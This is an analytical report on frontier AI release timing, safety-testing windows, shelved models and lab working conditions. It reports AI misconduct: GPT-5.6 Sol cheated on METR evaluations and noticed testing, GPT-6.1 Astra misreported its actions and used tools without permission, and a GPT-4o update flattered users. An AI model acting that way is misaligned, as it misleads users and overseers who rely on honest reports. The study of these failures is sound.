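The releases with the shortest times in the table are the least likely to be responses. o3-mini came out at most 11 days after R1, which is too little time for any lab to plan, train and test a model. GPT-6 Astra is an even clearer case. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review that takes its dates from official records, puts Astra's release one day after Gemini 3.8 Flash's. But the day before Google's release, OpenAI had already published *Path to Astra*, a long post about the model's cybersecurity risks and safeguards, which mentions an even earlier assessment of the model.

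Release dates can also be ambiguous. Deutscher (2026) published *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* on June 26, but OpenAI's own list of releases dates the model to July 9. That 13-day gap is as long as the interval between Gemini 3's release and Altman's memo. The Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and made it available online immediately, but published the weights, the files needed to run it independently, eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of open models, therefore recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when people can use it online, when they can download it, and when a particular group of users puts it to use.

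A model's release date can also depend on the country. Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the research organisation GovAI. A lab's response time is probably best measured from the day its staff could first try the rival's model or see its test results to the day of the lab's internal decision, though outsiders seldom know the second date.

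### How often releases fall close together by chance

Suppose a lab releases a notable model every 60 days on average, at random and without regard to its rivals. The chance that it releases nothing in *t* days is exp(−*t*/60), so the chance of at least one release in the 23 days after a rival's launch is 1 − exp(−23/60), or about 32%. The lab would appear to answer nearly a third of rival launches within 23 days even if it ignored them all.

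Observers usually watch more than one lab, and if three labs each released models at that rate, the chance that at least one did so within 23 days would be 68%. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) describes Gemini 3 as having "kicked off a flurry of model announcements", first Claude Opus 4.5 and then GPT-5.2. Timing alone doesn't prove that a release was a response to a rival. By that measure, Anthropic answered Google even faster than OpenAI did, but Amodei said weeks later that his company had no need for code reds.

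OpenAI's actual release dates give similar odds if we count only its main numbered models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code that includes a table of model releases, dates GPT-5 to August 2025, GPT-5.4 to March 2026 and GPT-5.5 to April. Adding GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra makes seven models and six gaps. The average gap was 61 to 66 days, depending on which day in August we count from.

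The odds rise sharply if smaller models also count. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, GPT-6 Astra on September 3, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. The gaps between these dates are 56, 19, 7 and 27 days, an average of just over 27.

| Releases counted | Average gap | Chance of at least one in 23 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical lab | 60 days | 32% |
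| OpenAI's main numbered models, August 2025 to September 2026 | 61–66 days | 29–31% |
| OpenAI's larger and smaller GPT models, July to October 2026 | 27 days | 57% |
| Flagships from seven labs, 2025 | 14 days | 81% |
| Flagships from seven labs, first half of 2026 | 8 days | 94% |

The last two rows use Segreto's averages, which are slightly too high for this purpose because the seven labs include the one that released first.

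The formula assumes that releases come at random, but the exact dates allow a check without that assumption. An OpenAI model would have followed a rival launch within 23 days if the launch fell in the last 23 days of any of the four gaps. Those days comprise 23 from the first gap, all of the second and third, and 23 from the fourth, or 72 days out of 109. A rival launching on a random day between July and October therefore had a 66% chance of an apparent reply from OpenAI. Four gaps are too few for the difference between 57% and 66% to mean much.

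The 23 days between Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 are therefore weak evidence of a response.

### What the datasets measure

Several research groups have compiled model release dates, nearly always for purposes other than studying how labs respond to rivals, and their counts differ widely. GovAI compiled 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 to find out which reached Europe late. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists 338 releases from a wider group of developers between January 2025 and October 2026, or about one every two days. It gives only the month of each release, which is too coarse for measuring how quickly labs respond.

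Economists use shorter lists. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) covers 47 models and dates them by each lab's own announcement where possible. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) studies share prices around 29 releases by five leading developers and 36 by other companies. It uses periods as short as two days, which is reasonable for share prices because investors can trade on news almost immediately. A lab needs weeks to respond, and at the pace of early 2026 about three more flagships would come out within any 23 days, so even a real response would be hard to match to the release that caused it.

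Counting only major releases makes an observer less likely to mistake a coincidence for a response to a rival. *Plotting AI model release cadence*, a blog post testing Ethan Mollick's claim that only Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up, counts just 11 major OpenAI releases from the start of 2023 to mid-2026. That is one every 116 days, which gives an 18% chance of a release in any 23-day period. However, this stricter count leaves fewer cases to study and misses product releases such as OpenAI's image generator.

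Another problem is that more frequent releases can look like faster responses to rivals. They can also look like faster progress, which is why one of the ways Epoch AI prepares its data on AI progress is to draw a straight line between records. Segreto's counts imply that an average lab released a flagship every 106 days in 2025 and every 55 days in the first half of 2026. If releases are random, the average wait from a rival's launch to the lab's next model equals that gap, so measured response times would have almost halved even if no lab had reacted to its rivals.

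The gap between labs' models is a better guide to how long it takes to match a rival. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in a study the previous October. Developers of open models often have fewer chips than OpenAI or Google, so a frontier lab could probably catch up faster. Still, four months is about five times as long as OpenAI took to release GPT-5.2 after Gemini 3, which is another reason to think that very quick responses consist mainly of work already under way.

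### What a proper test would need

To test whether labs time their releases in response to rivals, researchers would first need a complete list of releases. They should set the rules for inclusion before looking at the gaps, since the choice of list alone can change the probability of a coincidence from 18% to 94%. They would then need to estimate how many releases would fall soon after a rival's by chance. One way is to shift a lab's whole calendar forward or back by a random number of days, thousands of times, while keeping the gaps between its own releases the same. If few of the shifted calendars have as many releases soon after a rival's as the real one does, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

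Labs might still release models around the same time for shared reasons, such as getting a new generation of chips in the same season or wanting to launch before the December holidays. Researchers could allow for this by comparing the number of releases in the weeks before and after a strong rival release. Shared causes should produce extra releases in both periods, while responses should mostly come afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because a company can act on a launch it expects, as Google did when it announced Bard just before Microsoft presented the new Bing. A rival's strong model can also make a lab wait, as happened with Gemini 3.5 Pro, so hurried and delayed releases could cancel out in an average.

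The test would also need more cases than any single lab can currently supply. Suppose that a release would follow 30% of rival launches within 23 days by chance, and that deliberate responses raise the share to 50%. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), researchers would need about 44 rival launches. The 23-day periods after these launches mustn't overlap, so the data would have to cover at least 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Over a similar period, from 2023 to early 2026, the average gap between flagships fell from 38 days to 8, so the 30% baseline wouldn't stay constant for long enough. Pooling data from several labs would help, but only if they respond in similar ways.

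Internal launch plans would be far more useful than longer lists of dates. If researchers knew which launch date a lab had planned as of the day before a rival's release, they could see whether the lab changed it afterwards. Companies occasionally reveal something close to this. In his memo, Altman promised a model for the following week, and GPT-5.2 came out that week. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 and never released it.

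## What testing records and release decisions show about quality

Even a complete set of internal launch plans would show only whether rivals make labs hurry, not whether the models are worse as a result. A model's quality can mean how capable it is, how reliably it works for its users, or how adequately its developer tested it for safety, and a model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release in September 2026, was better than the company's earlier models at finishing hard tasks unaided, but worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done.

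### The record for each kind of quality

Capability has the fullest record, because developers publish benchmark scores at launch and independent firms run their own tests. Even so, the measurements can be too rough to show the effect of a few hurried weeks of development. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half its attempts. The model repeatedly cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

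The record on reliability is patchier. It consists of complaints, withdrawn updates, bug fixes and occasional admissions, such as Altman's about the prose of GPT-5.2. No lab is known to publish a regular count of faults by release. Faults also appear at labs with no known code reds, such as Anthropic. In April 2026 it admitted that its coding tool, Claude Code, had been performing worse and blamed bugs it had since fixed, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A fault that follows a sprint at another company is therefore weak evidence that the sprint caused it, unless faults are shown to be more frequent after sprints than at other times.

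The adequacy of safety testing is the hardest to judge, because a lab can skip tests and be lucky, or test carefully and still miss something. The evidence comes from system cards, outside evaluators and journalists who talk to staff. System cards describe the tests and give the scores, but seldom include the length of the testing period.

### One week for GPT-4o

The most detailed account of a short testing window is a Washington Post investigation, republished by the Sun Journal, into GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. OpenAI had recently adopted its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI invited staff to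 a launch party before testing began. Testers then did the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees, and one of the three people said "We basically failed at the process."

A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the work had taken one week and the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete the tests. In April the representative had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests turned up anything alarming. To prepare, staff rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

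The fallback plan was a safeguard because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a version that failed. But it couldn't protect against a danger that a week of testing was too short to find. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises leaders, that the group would have limited time. The short review is harder to defend than the short testing, because rehearsals can speed up tests, but advisers can't assess results before they exist.

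The employees complained about the process but expected the model to pass. The Post doesn't explain why OpenAI's leaders chose a date in May, so the episode shows that a fixed deadline put pressure on safety work, but not that a rival prompted the deadline.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, had access to the model from early March to late June 2024, or about 16 weeks. OpenAI could therefore truthfully cite nearly four months of testing and a critic one week, because the outside testers worked on snapshots from different stages of training, while the preparedness team needed the version OpenAI meant to launch. The outside testing also continued for weeks after the May launch, probably because OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

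### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to a summary by Chivers (2025), *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had fewer resources as well as less time, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless.

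When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework. That was a weak answer, because a policy on what to test doesn't show how many days the testers had.

With eight sources, it is hard to doubt that testing time has shortened, but the comparison with GPT-4's six months makes the change look more alarming than it is. OpenAI releases models far more often than it did then. By late 2025 it was releasing a new main model about every two months, so testing each finished model for six months would have left every release about three models out of date. Some of the newer models were also modest updates to ones it had already tested. Neither point shows that a few days of testing is enough for a model with new and dangerous abilities.

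More frequent releases shorten the testing window whether or not a code red is in force. City AM describes a general race with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's code red over DeepSeek came in the months before the Financial Times story, so it may have contributed to shorter testing. But nobody has shown that models released during the code red had shorter testing windows than those released before or after it.

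### Testing windows in 2026

No comparable number of days seems to be public for OpenAI's 2026 models. The records give other details, such as what evaluators could use and what they found.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around the model's safeguards, for GPT-5.5, which was released in April. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak they had verified. AISI couldn't properly test the final version of them. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

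METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before answering). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report, though METR says their review changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

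OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after deciding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the "critical" level in its framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By August 10, the company had announced a pause in parts of its work on Astra, and it released the model on September 3.

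| Model | Period on record | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Six months | Safety testing | City AM |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | Preparedness tests | Sun Journal |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About 16 weeks, partly after launch | Outside testers' access to successive versions | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's models, early 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | Safety evaluations | City AM |
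| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Unknown | AISI took six hours to defeat the safeguards | Transformer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Unknown | METR reported 13 days before general release | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unknown | At least 24 days between the announced pause and release | Axios |

The rows measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The length of a testing window is also a poor guide to what evaluators can learn in it. In AISI's six hours, experts found a serious weakness but had no chance to test the repair. For a hurried release, the time left between finding a fault and launching may matter more than the length of the whole window.

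A system card may also need correcting after launch. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company revised its alignment section six days after release, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. After 19 days it corrected scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the test. Both a rushed company and a careful one that kept checking its work would make corrections like these. OpenAI had slowed this release, so a shortage of time is not the obvious explanation.

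### The update that passed its tests

The best-documented failure of release testing at a frontier lab is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update prompted the spring code orange over sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank review of what happened.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

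Engineers combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory. They also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update did well in nearly every check:

- Automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
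- In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it.
- Safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy.
- Some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about changes in its tone and style, and nobody in this round of testing explicitly flagged sycophancy.

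OpenAI trusted the results of automated tests and A/B tests despite the experts' unease, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting these results over the people who had used the model.

OpenAI does not blame haste, a deadline or a rival for the failure. A company would rather admit to an imperfect test than a rushed one, but OpenAI's explanation is specific, and it would account for the failure even if there had been enough time for testing. If users like being flattered, a longer A/B test would have produced more evidence that they liked the update. Another week of hands-on testing might have helped if testers had turned a vague feeling into a clear description of the fault. Once the update was public, OpenAI needed only two days to see the problem, in a product that 500 million people were using every week,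 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company then planned an optional early-testing phase to bring in more users before a full launch.

The timing also makes a sprint a less likely cause. If OpenAI declared its code red over DeepSeek soon after R1 came out, and it lasted the usual six to eight weeks, it ended in March. The update probably came out after that, when OpenAI was releasing such updates routinely. Competition could still have contributed more gradually, by making OpenAI value the daily use that flattery increased.

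OpenAI also promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even where it couldn't measure them perfectly. Until then it had used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. Nearly 17 months later, a new model's deception stopped a release.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

By then OpenAI had changed how it organised its safety testing, though people disagree about how much. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which had tested GPT-4o in a week. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI called the change streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

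OpenAI then denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report, but Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, published the denial above the original article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first.

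The two accounts largely agree on who does the work but differ on whether several specialists with a shared boss still make up a team. Constantin worried that no single team could now see all the risks together. That concern is sensible, because a model that is moderately dangerous in each of two areas might be much more dangerous when someone combines them. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain has that overview. The arrangement probably works well if Jain has enough time and authority, but outsiders can't easily check either. Safety responsibilities at OpenAI have been hard to follow before. In 2025 a former employee told Obsolete that even staff couldn't tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises.

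Neither side mentions a rival's release, and there's no evidence that the reorganisation began as part of a sprint. It came a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which would seem a reason to strengthen the team, and before a share sale, which gives a company reasons to simplify its structure. OpenAI could still stop a release afterwards, since two months later Jain explained publicly why the company was giving up GPT-6.1 Astra.

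### Models that labs held back

Labs sometimes hold back a finished model even while rivals are catching up. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the second half of 2026, for different reasons and not always by choice.

In late June, Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for a staggered release, according to The Information. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", and it came on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. The delay shows that a government can slow a frontier lab, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted to slow down. One person familiar with Altman's remarks said he had presented the preview as the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. Anthropic,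 OpenAI's closest competitor, had already set a precedent in April by giving its Mythos model only to selected partners.

OpenAI chose to pause work on GPT-6 Astra, although the Hugging Face break-in had left it little choice. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the pause as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. According to the system card, OpenAI stopped any work that fell short of its new safeguards until the work met them. It also required models of this class to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely as coding agents. The pause lasted weeks, and OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release the model.

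GPT-6.1 Astra is much stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up the release altogether. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned an October debut. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Jain told the Wall Street Journal the model had got worse in two areas. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it would push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed to reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

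OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a bad time competitively. Google gave its first partners Gemini 4 Argon two days later. Nine months earlier, OpenAI's executives had refused some employees' requests for more time to improve GPT-5.2. The company may have become more cautious since then, but it also had less to lose by shelving the model than the timing suggests. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and it released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the news broke, so customers still had new models to use. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would also have been a large commercial risk after a summer of reports about AI agents misbehaving.

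Anthropic went further in November, when it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect and estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, about a fifteenth of the delay itself. This is probably partly because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime.

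The estimate is about how soon dangerous AI arrives, not whether the wait will improve Anthropic's next model. Six weeks could be very useful for securing computers and improving training data, even if it barely changes the wider pace of AI. Nobody will be able to judge whether the model is better for it until the company releases it.

All four decisions date from June to November 2026, and three of them followed the Hugging Face break-in. They are weak evidence of how labs behaved in 2023 or 2025, when the pressures were different. Companies also like to publicise such decisions, because they can expect some credit for shelving a model over safety. They have no reason to disclose that they overruled their testers and released a model on time.

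### A comparison nobody has made

To find out whether sprints lower quality, researchers would need to compare releases made during sprints with ordinary releases from the same lab on the same measures. They would have to classify each release before looking at how it turned out. A reasonable rule is to count it as a sprint release if a competitive sprint was under way during its last six weeks of post-training and testing, the stages a sprint can most easily change.

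| Kind of quality | Measure | How to keep it fair |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Improvement on the lab's previous model | Run every model through one fixed set of independent tests |
| Reliability | Faults the lab confirms and updates it withdraws within 30 days | Use one definition of a serious fault and allow for the number of users |
| Adequacy of safety testing | Days with the final version; share of planned tests finished; serious faults the tests missed | Have the evaluators record the dates and the plan in advance |

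Scores in published system cards can't reliably show how quality changes between releases. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that it keeps changing its policies, test questions and grading, so readers generally shouldn't compare the new scores with those in older cards. To make the comparison, researchers would have to rerun the old models in the versions customers received at launch, and labs would have to keep those versions available.

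There are also far too few sprints to judge their effect on quality. Of OpenAI's seven main numbered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, only GPT-5.2 came out during a declared code red. GPT-5.1 came out during the code orange, and most of the 2026 models came out after Simo described the company as acting "as if" in a code red. GPT-5 may be the only ordinary release in the group, but this is uncertain because nobody has dated the code red over Claude.

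If one ordinary release in five has a serious fault within a month, and a sprint doubles that risk, researchers would need about 80 releases of each kind to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. At two code reds a year, with one major release in each, OpenAI would take 40 years to produce 80 sprint releases. Researchers would need fewer releases if they used a graded quality score instead of counting serious faults. If sprints lowered the score by a full standard deviation, a very large effect, about 17 releases of each kind would be enough, but 17 sprint releases would still take more than eight years.

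Several things could mislead researchers even with enough cases:

- Leaders declare a sprint when their products are falling behind, so the models that follow may be weak for reasons older than the sprint.
- Labs may use a sprint to release small updates or models that were nearly finished. A fair comparison needs ordinary releases of a similar size.
- A sprint can bring in extra testers and computing power as well as a tighter deadline, and the two effects could cancel out.
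- Journalists and rival developers look harder at a model released during a code red, so they will find more of its faults.
- Testing methods, safety rules and government reviews changed so much between 2024 and 2026 that an early sprint release and a late ordinary one differ in many other ways.
- Models that labs never release drop out of the comparison. If a lab shelves poor models in calm months but releases them in a sprint, leaving out the shelved ones would hide how the sprint had changed its decisions.
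- Newer models are better at noticing when someone is testing them. METR saw a good deal of this in GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that if later models showed far fewer faults, they might simply have learned to avoid detection.

Labs could start now to include in every system card the dates when evaluators received the final version and finished testing it, along with any planned tests they did not run. Outsiders could then at least see whether testing windows get shorter when a rival releases a strong model.

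## Working hours, departures and staff accounts

When a lab's leaders call a sprint, employees work harder, and some lose sleep and time with their families. Frontier labs don't publish their staff's working hours, so outsiders depend on leaked memos, interviews and essays by former employees.

### Reported hours

In a February 2025 memo, Sergey Brin told Google employees working on Gemini that 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity" and recommended coming to the office at least every weekday. Fortune (2025), citing The New York Times, reports that he also warned that working longer could lead to burnout. He complained that "a number of folks work less than 60 hours" and that a few did the bare minimum, so the memo is better evidence of pressure from leadership than of a 60-hour norm.

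Reports from later that year give higher figures. In *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, published in The Wall Street Journal on October 22, Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) wrote that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Their story is about a small group at the top, but PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* extended the claim to anyone who works for America's AI giants. The Journal story appeared almost six weeks before OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3, so the code red can't explain those hours.

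Payment data, which don't rely on anyone's memory, also suggest more weekend work. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) cites the card company Ramp, which saw a jump in weekend takeaway orders on company cards in San Francisco. But Ramp's data cover the city's companies generally, so the jump could have come entirely from companies other than frontier labs.

The closest 2026 equivalent is a set of BBC interviews, which TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) summarised in August. Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees said major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former technical employee of OpenAI, who left in 2025, recalled working at least 70 hours most weeks, with regular "crisis meetings" and weekend visits to the office to check that nothing had broken. They now work 50 to 60 hours a week at another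 AI startup, except during sprints.

If an ordinary week is 70 hours and a sprint week is 90, as these interviews suggest, an employee works 160 extra hours over an eight-week sprint, or four standard working weeks. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different people, and those who agree to talk to a reporter about overwork have probably done more of it than most.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic didn't have to do code reds, but its staff evidently still go through intense pushes, with 90-hour weeks. TechSpot doesn't link these pushes to rival releases, so they may be ordinary work before a launch.

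Concentrating on one goal can also make work harder for people outside the favoured team. Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, told the BBC that the company had shifted processors and memory to AI projects and that its internal engineering systems had begun to fail more often. Engineers often had to work through the night to deal with the failures. Shali said his sleep and health had improved since he left.

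### The week off in July 2025

OpenAI gave most of its staff a week off in July 2025, though executives kept working. Press accounts differ on the hours staff had worked before the break. Firstpost, drawing on a report by Wired, wrote that many had worked 80 hours a week, while TechRepublic wrote in *‘Not Sitting Idly By’* that some had worked up to 80. If TechRepublic's account is right, the average could have been far below 80.

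The break was partly for rest, but OpenAI was also trying to keep its researchers, whom Meta was hiring away. Mark Chen told staff that it felt as if someone had "broken into our home". OpenAI's executives warned in the same memo that Meta might use the quiet week to press people for a decision. Chen said the company was adjusting pay and talking "around the clock" with employees who had other offers.

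One week off barely reduces average hours. Someone who works 80 hours a week for 25 weeks and rests for the 26th still averages 77. The break may have mattered more as a sign that leaders had noticed people were tired, but no known record shows how staff felt before and after it.

### What staff say about sprints

*Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay from the summer of 2025 by the engineer Calvin French-Owen, is the fullest first-hand account of a sprint and one of the most favourable. It describes how a team of about 17 people built the coding product Codex in seven weeks. French-Owen returned early from paternity leave to join them. Most nights he was up until 11 or midnight, his newborn woke him at 5:30, and he headed back to the office at 7. He also worked most weekends. The night before the launch, five team members stayed up until 4 a.m. and came back for the announcement at 8.

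Five weekdays from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. come to 80 hours, before any weekend work. French-Owen must have spent some of that time eating and seeing his family, but his account makes the higher press figures believable for a sprint. He called the sprint probably the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade and "unquestionably one of the highlights of my career". He also thanked Leah, who had done most of the childcare during the late nights, a burden that a survey of employees alone would miss.

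No particular rival release prompted the Codex sprint. In November 2024, OpenAI had set a goal of launching a coding agent, and the boom in AI coding tools then added pressure. As in a code red, OpenAI reassigned staff quickly. When the team asked for experienced ChatGPT engineers, two arrived the next day. But French-Owen warns that there is "no single OpenAI experience", because some teams sprint all the time while others work at a steady pace.

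The employee who told Kahn and colleagues that the December code red was good for the ChatGPT team said people had been "starting to get distracted" by the company's other work, and that the code red would bring them back to the core product. French-Owen's essay supports this complaint. Months earlier, he had listed hardware, image generation, coding agents and several other fields in which OpenAI wanted to compete, along with some it hadn't announced. Brad Lightcap made much the same argument in the interview that Nusca (2025) summarised, but he was an executive defending a decision the company had already made. The employee had less reason to promote the decision, and would have noticed if the distractions had continued.

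Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also said Brin's hands-on return had "been fantastic", according to Fortune (2026), and credited him with helping to secure resources for training large models. Hassabis could hardly have criticised one of Google's founders in public, so his praise doesn't show how staff felt about the 60-hour memo.

Meta employees told the BBC that colleagues spoke of being "drafted" when managers moved them to AI teams with little warning. "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit," said one former employee, who also said the work had no clear endpoint. Meta has since reportedly softened its approach.

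The contrast with Codex suggests that long hours are easier to bear when people have chosen the project and can see its end. French-Owen had both advantages, and he worked with a small senior team on a product that succeeded. He also wrote that he might return to OpenAI, which gave him a reason to write kindly about the company. Nobody seems to have published a comparable essay about a sprint that failed, or about spending eight weeks on a paused project.

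### Retention and job moves

If sprints drove people out, the labs that run the most should have trouble keeping staff. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people through its Beacon platform, measured the share of people hired by each lab at least two years earlier who had stayed for two years. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) gives Meta's figure as 64%. At first sight the figures fit, since OpenAI has the most known sprints and kept fewer people than Anthropic, which has no declared ones.

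But these people joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so their two years had ended by early 2025, around the time of OpenAI's code red over DeepSeek and well before the one over Gemini 3. The period also includes November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman, which could by itself have led some people to leave. The only known sprint that clearly falls within the period is Google's, which began in December 2022. DeepMind's retention was nearly as high as Anthropic's, but most of the pressure in that sprint fell on the Bard team, which wasn't then part of DeepMind.

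SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Its researchers expected some of the imbalance, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff.

Another common measure is the number of people a lab hires for each one who leaves. SignalFire published these ratios for engineers in August 2025, and Tech Today's *SignalFire* repeats them from The Wall Street Journal. Fortune (2026) reports ratios that the data firm Zeki calculated for researchers and advanced engineers.

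| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per exit, year to August 2025 (SignalFire) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per exit (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

Anthropic's ratio is eight times higher in Zeki's data than in SignalFire's. The two firms count different jobs over different periods, so companies' ratios are comparable only within a column.

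Even within a column, the ratio mostly measures growth. A company has to replace everyone who leaves and hire more people to grow, so its hires per exit equal 1 + *g*/*a*, where *g* is its yearly growth and *a* is the share of staff who leave each year. Suppose two labs each lose 15% of their staff every year. A lab that doubles in size that year hires 7.7 people per exit, while one that grows by 15% hires only two and looks far worse, although its staff are no more likely to leave.

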